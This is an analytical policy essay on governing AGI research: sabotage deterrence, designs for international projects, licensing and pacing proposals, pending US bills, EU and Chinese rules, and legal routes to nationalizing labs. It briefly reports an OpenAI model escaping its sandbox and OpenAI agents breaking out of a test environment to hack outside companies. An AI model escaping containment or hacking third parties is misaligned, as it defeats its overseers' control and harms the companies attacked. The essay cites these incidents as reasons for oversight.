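*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, predicts sabotage rather than open war. It argues that a rival has reason to disable an American superintelligence project whether or not it expects the US to keep control of the AI, because an AI that escaped control would threaten everyone and one that obeyed the US would threaten its enemies. The paper calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction,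 in which nuclear powers hold back because each could destroy the other.

A saboteur could begin by spying, then secretly corrupt the training data or the weights so that the finished model performs badly. The precedent is Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iran's nuclear enrichment program. Later steps would be open attacks on cooling systems or power plants, missile strikes on data centers and, in the worst case, a wider conflict. Burying the data centers would take three to five times as long as building ordinary ones and bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. It also would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes a similar standoff and also considers it a possible default.

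Hendrycks and colleagues direct this argument against the Manhattan Project that the congressional commission recommended. They picture a compound in the American desert that satellites could easily find and that would have to employ many Chinese citizens as researchers. But a rival would have reason to sabotage a project because of what it might build, whoever owns it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves write that large corporations are already financing several "AI Manhattan Projects". A private lab close to superintelligence would be a target too, as Harris and Harris argued. A national project adds to the danger mainly by announcing a hostile purpose and by putting everything where one attack could destroy it.

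The standoff may also be less stable than the nuclear one. A missile launch is unmistakable, but states have not agreed on what would show that a training run has become a bid for domination. Training runs often have unpredictable results even without interference, so a state might overlook real sabotage or blame a rival for an ordinary failure. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree in advance on what they would do at each stage, build large data centers away from cities, and allow inspections. An AI inspector might examine the code on site and report only whether the facility was building a forbidden model.

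Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence. They compare the situation to a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it believes that the other will. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other state holds back. A state does better by holding back too if

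10p > 2p + 1(1 − p), so p > 1/9

With these payoffs, a state should hold back even if it thinks there is only a 12 percent chance that its rival will do the same. Even far from perfect inspections could therefore be good enough.

The result depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. If that were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would be the better choice whatever the other state did. A president who believed that American scientists could control superintelligence might value it that highly. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own AI and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent sure that China would not build one.

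Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026) also think that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary one would last, because armed forces want many of the abilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Katzke and Futerman reply that the necessary data centers are too large to hide and that a superintelligence project would look different from most civilian AI. Their second point is weak, because companies also train commercial models in enormous data centers. Katzke and Futerman concede that control would become harder if developers learned to use fewer machines or spread the work over many places.

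### Designs that try to keep the benefits

Several writers have tried to design a central project that avoids the worst of these dangers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests ways to make a US project safer, without taking a position on whether there should be one. She proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or reject new training runs and wider permissions for existing models. Both junior staff and leaders could start an emergency pause. The project would also develop technology for verifying compliance with a future international agreement, so that it could change course if AGI proved too hard to control.

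Her plan relies on getting bad news to the top quickly. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, after each set increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed any ability on a list of dangerous abilities. For emergencies, she suggests a version of CRITIC, the system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. Staff who disagreed with a decision could stay anonymous by having someone else argue their case.

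These measures would be most useful early on, while people could still switch the model off. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a central project from ignoring its checks once it had enormous power, and a board with only legal authority does not fully solve that problem. The safeguards also do little to reassure China, which has no seat on the board.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a US-led project that includes American allies and private companies. The model is the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds with subcontractors from several countries. The United States would make the decisions, but its allies could object or leave. Their departure would hurt the project, because the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan supply essential parts of the chip industry. A rival would have less reason to fear a surprise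 attack, because the United States would find it hard to plan one without its partners noticing.

Belfield ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project comes first on five: legitimacy, safety, avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. The national project is the most secure but comes last on avoiding a race, keeping the peace and resisting misuse. Private projects come first only on feasibility, where the allied project is last. If all seven counted equally, private and national projects would tie, so the choice between them depends on which qualities matter most. The rankings are Belfield's judgments, and the allied project's lead on peace assumes that China would see a coalition of its rivals as less threatening than the United States alone.

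Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes an older organization that gave allies real votes. The United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide system of communications satellites. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions needed another 12.5 percent. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5 percent, so these decisions needed at least some European support. Intelsat covered every inhabited continent by 1969, and a new agreement in 1973 capped the American share at 40 percent.

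The United States could have built the Intelsat satellite system alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a shared system served that purpose better. This is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share control of a strategic technology. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because armed forces had their own satellites and Intelsat never gave any member the means to defeat the others.

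Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the model. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough for most decisions. Major decisions, such as releasing an AI model or choosing its goals, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders. Members would ban all other frontier training on their territory and hire one or more companies to do the work.

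The plan adds physical checks to its voting rules to keep a powerful project from ignoring them. Half of the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut any of them down with a kill switch. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. These checks would not stop the United States from secretly training another model elsewhere, though, and a hostile or frightened government could use a kill switch to halt the work for bad reasons.

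China would not be a founder but could join later. The plan leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that more likely. Countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap access to the project's AI and a share of its equity. If China refused to join, its government would see the project much as it would see the American one that Hendrycks and colleagues warn about.

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose the most complete monopoly in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would enforce a worldwide moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits, while companies could still make narrow AI for particular tasks. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed facilities, an isolated computer network, security clearances and a global limit on computing power.

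If every major power joined, MAGIC would end the race, and no member would have a reason to bomb the project. Hausenloy and colleagues deliberately leave aside the hardest questions, which are whether governments would accept the moratorium and how they would enforce it. MAGIC would also need protection against a takeover, since nobody outside it would have comparable AI.

| Design | Who controls it | Who checks it | Main weakness |
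|---|---|---|---|
| American project with safeguards | Project leaders and the president | Expert board, Congress and staff who can call a pause | Leaders may ignore legal checks once the AI is powerful |
| US-led allied partnership | The US government | Allies and companies that can object or leave | Hard to set up, and leaving may come too late |
| Intelsat for AGI | Founding states, with 52% of votes for the US | Other founders, through votes, kill switches and split weights | The US could build a second model in secret |
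| MAGIC | Member states jointly | Member states only | Needs a worldwide ban, and has no outside rival to restrain it |

Hadshar and Davidson think that how well either arrangement is done matters more than the number of projects. They suggest that a central project could do only the basic training and safety tests, then give many companies access to models almost as good as its best, which the companies would adapt and sell. Alternatively, several private labs could continue but would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. That would give the state a veto over the most dangerous step without giving anyone a monopoly.

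## Can a state govern AGI research without owning it?

A state can veto dangerous training runs at labs it does not own, test their models, license releases, limit how quickly new models improve on old ones, and make labs assess their own risks. These powers differ mainly in how early officials can step in and how much they need to know. In 2026 members of Congress, lab employees and the head of a leading lab proposed versions of all of them.

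### What each power requires

A mandatory risk assessment leaves most of the work to the developer, which has to write down what a new model might do, what could go wrong and which precautions it will take. The state has to make the assessment a legal duty, penalize false statements and have a few people who can recognize a bad assessment. If the duty begins at release, it doesn't cover models that a lab uses only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox.

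Outside testing gives officials evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. Testers try to get the model to do something dangerous, such as break into a copy of a company's network, and compare the result with a threshold. They need access to the model, computing power and knowledge of the weapon or attack in question. A successful attempt shows that the model has the ability, but a failed one does not rule it out, because someone else may find a better way to get the model to do it.

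Licensing requires a lab to satisfy an official before it releases a model, instead of letting it go ahead unless the government finds a reason to stop it. When nobody is sure whether a model should be released, the lab therefore has to wait. The agency needs a clear standard, a deadline for its decisions and enough staff to meet it, and the lab needs somewhere to appeal.

Fines work better when the regulator can also block a release. Suppose a lab gains G by skipping a precaution, the regulator catches it with probability d, and the fine is F. A fine alone deters the lab only if

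dF > G

If the regulator can also block the release, the lab keeps its gain only when it escapes detection, so the condition becomes

dF > (1 − d)G

For a gain of $20 billion and an 80 percent chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $25 billion without the power to block and $5 billion with it.

Blocking a training run happens even earlier, so it can also prevent the model from being stolen or escaping. But officials have to decide before the model exists, using the lab's plans and results from earlier models. They also have to know about the run, which is easier when it needs a huge data center.

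A state can limit the pace of research by capping the computing power labs use, blocking more advanced models until safeguards catch up, or making labs wait between models.

### Pacing the Frontier

Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported on "Pacing the Frontier", an employees' statement published in late July. The signatories, who included senior executives, wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one ever became necessary. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

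The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that OpenAI supported the statement. Thezvi argued that if nobody prepared, labs and governments would be unable to coordinate in an emergency or would have to use much worse methods. A lab that slows down alone mostly helps its competitors, which is the difficulty in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Anthropic called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

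Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a more detailed plan in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of the frontier. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he believes companies can build it safely, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

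*AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, by the technology writer Parekh (2026), says the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would have to assess a model when they began to train it or use it internally. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would examine the model, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. In a second article, Parekh calls this close to a license to train. He also reports that Amodei wants a defined administrative process to keep these decisions from being arbitrary or secretive.

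In September Amodei suggested controlling the pace either by limiting the computing power used for capabilities research or by blocking models that passed a capability threshold without matching safety and security. He now prefers the threshold because it rewards labs for making models safer, whereas a cap on computing power slows careful and careless labs equally.

The speed limit targets recursive self-improvement, in which each AI helps to build a better one and the cycle gets faster. Amodei wants a lab to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. It can still use its new models for safety and security research during the wait.

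The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this hopelessly weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he compares the industry to a car going 90 kilometers an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. In his view, the driver should stop, but Amodei is offering to slow down to 85.

Häggström supposes that, once self-improvement takes off, six more generations of Claude would bring AI to a critical level. If we also assume that the next model takes six months to build and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the six generations would take just under 12 months. A 14-day wait for each generation would add about three months in total, and a 90-day wait would add about 18.

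The sixth model would take less than a week to build, so by then nearly all the time would be spent waiting. A fixed wait is attractive mainly because it has little effect while progress is slow and the most effect when progress is fastest. The real delay would be shorter if older models kept doing the same research during the wait, which Anthropic's pledge allows.

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's. Altman and Brockman want shared limits on how far AI can surpass people, and would raise them only as safeguards prove effective. But Parekh points out that they name no government role, waiting period or means of enforcement, so each lab would still have to trust its rivals to respect the limits.

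### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had written by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stricter state laws.

The FRONTIER Act is the mildest of the proposals. The original bipartisan bill, from July, required audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with duties that depended on a developer's size. It also replaced differing state rules with uniform national standards, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's revised version drops this restriction on state rules and contains no binding federal safety standards.

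Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require labs to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like FRONTIER, it relies on independent organizations for testing. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would instead place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use or release. Its sponsors would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

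SAFE is the only one of the three that deals directly with pace. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how quickly a lab's models improve or the resources used to build them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect forbid fully automated AI research.

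Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw superintelligence and any system with one of several "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under a ban, regulators wouldn't have to judge each model's safeguards, but somebody would still have to define what the ban covers. The magazine Reason's *Bernie Sanders' ‘Superintelligence’ Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects in its title that the definition is too broad.

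| Proposal | Who decides | When | On what standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Left open, with a role for the US government | If a slowdown becomes necessary | None given |
| Amodei's framework | A government agency, helped by licensed testers | From the start of training | Safety and security must match capability |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | A Commerce Department regulator, helped by independent testers | When a model appears dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
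| MONITOR Act | A Commerce Department regulator, helped by independent testers | Before release | Official approval after evaluation |
| SAFE AI Act | The Commerce Secretary, helped by government evaluators | Before internal use or release | Government safety standards, with possible limits on pace |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, in the law itself | Before anyone builds the system | Whether it is superintelligent or has a listed trait |

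MONITOR's license would not have covered the OpenAI model that escaped its sandbox, because OpenAI had not tried to release it. SAFE and Amodei's framework would apply to such a model earlier, but they would also give officials access to work that companies now keep private.

As of early December 2026, none of these proposals was law. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers. House committees had approved 11 over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reported no timetable for a Senate vote on Kennedy's bill, Sanders's ban or a safety bill from Senator Josh Hawley.

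Bills that have not passed will lapse when a new Congress meets in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which may help, but President Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

### The rules already in force

President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a pre-release review without requiring a license. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency 60 days to design a classified test of how well models can attack computer systems. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to a first group of trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

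The order, as quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, rules out any reading that would authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". A developer can refuse to take part. But another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), warned that companies could come to feel they have to accept the review periods and partner lists. Hashim and colleagues suggest that this has largely happened when they describe MONITOR's licensing system as formalizing the administration's current approach.

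A voluntary system that companies are afraid to refuse has some of the drawbacks of licensing without its protections. The labs have no statutory standard to meet and no clear decision to appeal. The test is classified, so the public cannot see the threshold. It also covers only cyberattacks, so the ability to help design a biological virus would not by itself make a model qualify.

The White House added another voluntary arrangement in September. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

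*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the accord gained deadlines in December. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. The companies write the standards themselves, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

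The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, to document their models, give information to companies that build on them, publish a summary of the training data and follow a copyright policy. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties took effect.

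The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of that number is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights crosses the line after about 17 trillion fragments. Its developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks, then test the model for dangerous behavior, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and guard the model against theft.

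A threshold of this kind is useful because a lab can calculate before training starts whether a model will exceed it. But it measures the computing power used in training, not the model's abilities. Some of the researchers Harris and Harris interviewed thought a new method could make training ten times more efficient. A model trained that way could fall well below the threshold and still have the same abilities as one above it. A regulator could use computing power to decide which models to examine, and tested abilities to decide what to do about them.

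A developer does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model, but the Commission can demand access, order changes, restrict the model or have it withdrawn, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with sales of $100 billion, the maximum fine is $3 billion. By the earlier formula, that fine together with a ban would deter a lab from gaining a $20 billion advantage only if its chance of getting caught was above 87 percent.

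The Act also covers research less thoroughly than products. It exempts models built purely for scientific research, most research done before a model reaches the market, and military uses. Europe can therefore refuse to let its citizens use a dangerous American model, but it has much less power over whether an American lab trains one.

### How China steers private labs

China licenses products too. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. The rules cover political content as well as safety, and exempt research that a company does not offer to the public.

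The government influences research mostly through what it buys and supplies, a system the Cairo Review calls state steering. The agency that supervises the central government's companies pushes them to invest in computing power and to join AI projects with private firms. The current five-year plan includes government purchases of computing services, leasing of computing power, model evaluation and national monitoring of how computing power is used. A private lab that needs scarce computing power and large customers has good reason to follow official guidance.

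Seizing China's AI labs might drive away their engineers and would gain Beijing little, since it can already steer them. The Cairo Review adds that a leading lab depends on paying customers, freedom to try new designs and contact with researchers elsewhere. A seized lab that answered to officials could therefore fall behind, even with privileged access to the state's computers.

Official policies suggest that Chinese leaders take this seriously. They stress attracting talent, reforming pay and letting researchers move between companies and institutes, and a 2025 law reaffirmed the place of private business in the economy. These measures are fairly good evidence of what officials worry about, but weaker evidence that a state lab would do badly, because Beijing has not taken over a leading lab and there are no results to compare.

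Steering can do some of the same damage if officials overdo it. The Cairo Review predicts that Beijing would take harsher measures if an indispensable lab resisted guidance on military or security matters, if a model caused a serious incident, or if war broke out over Taiwan. Even then, by its account, the first steps would be tighter licensing, mandatory government access and direct control over computing power.

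China's example shows that a state can greatly influence AI labs without owning them. A drawback of this model for other countries is that a government that can cut off a company's computers and customers does not need to persuade a court that it has a good reason.

### Would regulation protect the largest labs?

Critics of licensing fear regulatory capture and have some reason to be suspicious when the head of a leading lab proposes the rules. David Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Anthropic already does much of what the plan would require of its competitors.

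Part of the answer is to exempt small developers, as Amodei proposes and the original FRONTIER Act partly did with its tiers. Startups far from the frontier would then avoid the burden of compliance. The problem returns when a startup catches up and has to satisfy an agency that has dealt with the same few companies for years. Published standards would help it more than an exemption, since it could plan for them.

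The waiting period should worry newcomers least. In Anthropic's version, it applies only to models that advance the frontier, so it holds back the leader while others catch up. A company trying to protect its position would be unlikely to choose this rule unless it expected to fall behind.

### Who would do the testing?

Under the June order, the NSA, an intelligence agency, leads the evaluation of commercial models. It has experts in computer attacks, but the choice also shows how few civilian agencies could do the work. The order told the government's personnel office to expand hiring of cybersecurity specialists by August 1, according to the law firm Linklaters. Testing for biological weapons or loss of control would require other experts, and the labs can pay them far more than the government can.

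SAFE would demand the most from the government because its own staff would do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR would need fewer federal employees, but would depend on honest private testers. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that the White House accord needs rules for auditors too, because otherwise auditors who do the work properly may lose business to those who don't.

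Financial auditing had the same weakness. After the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies, and limited the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited. An AI regulator could similarly license testers, assign them to labs and check a sample of their work. This would take far fewer officials than testing every model, though those officials would still need enough skill to spot a poor test.

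The slowness of government is harder to fix. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Tolkien's Treebeard, who needs a whole day to say hello. Most of SAFE would take effect 18 months after it passed, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but for the first 18 months would lack most of the standards and evaluators that the bill provides for.

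### Would rivals abroad overtake?

Parekh reports that Amodei acknowledges American labs are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If each new model required a 90-day wait and Chinese labs kept their present pace, a six-month lead would be gone after two models and a twelve-month lead after four. Losing this lead is the most serious drawback of a national limit on the pace of AGI research.

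The calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. If Chinese labs learn much from American models and papers, slowing American labs will slow them too. Amodei also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China, to preserve the American lead while labs use some of it to work on safety. Those controls could give China another reason to see American safety policy as hostile, and so make it less willing to agree to limits of its own.

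The Cairo Review argues that when Washington delays or restricts American models for undisclosed reasons, foreign governments and companies have more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. This is mostly an argument against unpredictable intervention, because a customer abroad can plan much more easily around a license with a known test and a fixed deadline than around a sudden request from the White House.

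### Institutional reform and resilience

Some researchers doubt that policy should center on control over a few labs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) take a position between those who expect superintelligence to remake society and those who defend the status quo. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think that people and organizations will change more slowly and that this will set the pace of AI's effects.

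They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence, partly because they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose answers it can check and its performance on open-ended ones. They want governments to reform their institutions, and they describe society's resilience as the most neglected defense against AI risks.

Resilience means limiting the damage whichever model causes it. Hospitals can fix flaws in their software before attackers find them, and companies that make DNA can screen their orders. Unlike a license, these measures also work against foreign models and against weights that have already been published or stolen. The June order includes one such measure, a voluntary clearinghouse in which agencies and companies coordinate to find software flaws and distribute fixes.

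The case is strongest for dangers that people can prepare for one at a time, and it does not depend on forecasting when AGI will arrive. It is less convincing for a model that acts on its own. In July, Axios reported, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken out of a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Slow adoption of new software by offices would not have delayed them. A lab also does not need society to adopt its models before it uses them to build better ones. Anthropic said in June that Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the company's internal code.

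If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right about the pace of change, a government can spend most of a limited budget on resilience and let regulation develop gradually. The case for a power to stop training is stronger if AI research speeds up sharply inside the labs, because repairing the world's software and reforming its institutions will take years.

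## Can governments take over AI research, and by what legal means?

Some AI researchers would accept inspections and licenses but fear that a government will take over their work. It could seize a model, bar researchers from discussing their own research by classifying it, or turn a system they built for peaceful purposes into a weapon.

Some executives also see a risk of nationalization. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that the head of Palantir, which sells software to the US military, said an industry that took everyone's office jobs and refused to help the armed forces should expect to be nationalized.

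In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic supply Claude on the Pentagon's terms, after the company refused to let Claude be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. No single American law lets a president take over an AI lab, so a president would have to combine several older laws, most of them written to deal with factories, patents and bombs.

### The Defense Production Act

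Hegseth's threat relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950. Congress passed it to organize industry for the Korean War, but a president can use it without a war or an emergency. The US Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* (2018) requires only that the president judge an order "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The president may then make a capable company accept the order and fill it before any other, and may also allocate "materials, services, and facilities".

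Priority orders are routine. FEMA, the federal disaster agency, tells contractors they must accept one if they normally sell the item and can meet the delivery terms. A lab that sells access to its model would therefore have to serve the Pentagon first. But *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that a company may usually refuse to supply something it does not sell, or to serve a buyer who rejects its regular terms. The Commerce Department can override both exceptions.

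It is less clear whether the Pentagon could remove a lab's rules on how customers use its model. Government lawyers would argue that the Pentagon wants the same product on different terms, and that the power to allocate services includes a power to set conditions. The lab would reply that it doesn't sell the model to anyone without those rules. Rozenshtein thinks the statute's wording slightly favors the government. But presidents have barely used the allocation power since the Korean War, and courts are wary of finding sweeping powers in vague statutes.

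Forcing a lab to retrain a model so that it stops refusing requests would be harder to defend, because the result looks much more like a new product. It might also violate the First Amendment, if courts treat a developer's decisions about what a model will say as editorial choices.

The allocation power applies more easily to chips and data centers than to model weights. A president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defense before controlling its distribution in the civilian market. This is easy to argue for advanced chips but hard to argue for weights, because anyone who has them can copy them. A president could therefore favor one lab by sending it scarce computing power, without taking any other lab's model.

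The Act also allows a president to demand records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony, according to the US Code's *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel*. President Biden's 2023 order used this power to collect safety-test results. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no agency already has adequate data, and they generally must protect confidential submissions. Anyone who willfully refuses risks a $10,000 fine or a year in prison, and a court can order compliance. The information must help the government administer the Act, which includes studying what American industry can do for defense, so the power is better suited to asking what a model can do than to demanding the model itself, for which it is a poor basis. The national security law site Lawfare doubts that the Act would be a stable basis even for mandatory vetting of models.

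The Act no longer allows the government to seize property. The original version did, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense, and repealed it in 2009. Priority orders also exclude employment contracts, so a president cannot use them to make researchers stay.

A stopgap law extended the remaining powers only to December 11, 2026 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). According to the law firm Haynes Boone, agencies cannot issue new priority contracts if these powers lapse, as they did in autumn 2025, though the power to demand information lasts two more years.

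A House bill would renew the Act until 2031 but allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) reports that a committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. This limit might restrain a president less than it appears to, because presidents can declare national emergencies themselves.

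### When can the state make research secret?

The executive order on classification that President Obama signed in 2009 lets the U.S. government classify only information that it owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. The order doesn't cover a private lab's independent research, but if the lab takes a defense contract, officials can classify the work it does under that contract.

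The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers private work, but only after someone applies for a patent. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defense agencies. If an agency decides that publication would harm national security, the office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret, and it withholds the patent. An order lasts up to a year, but the office can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and face up to two years in prison. Inventors can appeal to the Commerce Secretary and claim compensation for their losses.

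AI labs can avoid most of this by not applying for patents. They already protect their weights and many of their training methods as trade secrets, which they do not have to register with anyone.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts data on the design of nuclear weapons, the production of nuclear material and the use of that material to generate energy, even without a patent application or a contract. The restriction applies from the moment the data exists, even if a private citizen worked it out at home, so lawyers call such data "born secret". The government can prosecute people who disclose it with intent to harm the United States, or with reason to believe that disclosure will do so, and can ask a court to block disclosure beforehand.

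The Atomic Energy Act could apply to AI in one narrow case. A model that worked out a nuclear bomb design would be producing restricted data, and the government might argue that weights able to reproduce the design contain it. But the Act does not cover methods for training models. Congress would need a new law to make AGI research secret from the moment it is created, and defining that research would be difficult because the mathematics behind a dangerous model is also used in translation software and medical scanners.

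### Export controls and government use of patents

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license before anyone sends certain goods, software or technology abroad. The requirement applies when the department puts an item on its control list or notifies a company that a particular transfer needs a license. Officials can refuse the license, and violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

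The rules also apply inside the United States. If a lab shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign citizen in California, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Permanent residents and refugees do not count as foreign. A lab may therefore need a license before one of its own foreign engineers can read its code. The government's June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models also covered the company's foreign employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

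Export controls may give officials more influence over daily research than any of the other laws, because many researchers at American labs are foreign citizens. A lab also has little chance of overturning a decision, because Congress exempted export controls from the usual court review of agencies, though constitutional claims remain possible. But export controls only restrict transfers of technology and do not entitle the government to a copy of it. The department's rules also exempt published technology and fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. The department could narrow those exemptions, but it would risk a First Amendment challenge.

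28 U.S.C. 1498 lets the US government and its authorized contractors use any patented invention without the owner's permission, but it doesn't let them keep the invention secret. The owner can't get a court order to stop them, but can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation". The military could therefore use a lab's patented training method and pay later, but it wouldn't get the code, the weights or the unwritten knowledge needed to make the method work well.

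### Three cases that set limits

In April 1952, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The companies sued, as Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* recounts. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that he could not do this without authority from Congress. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in a separate opinion that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action and weakest when Congress opposes it.

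A president who seized an AI lab by decree would have a weaker case than Truman had, because Congress has since repealed one of the two statutes that allowed seizures in his time, a part of the Defense Production Act. The other, in the draft law of 1948, still allows a president to take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it is a poor fit for a model that a lab also sells to the public.

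*Youngstown* does not restrain Congress, however. jhallard assumes that when the stakes are high enough, a government will rewrite the law to get what it wants. That is plausible after a frightening attack, but the Fifth Amendment would still require the government to pay just compensation for any private property it took for public use.

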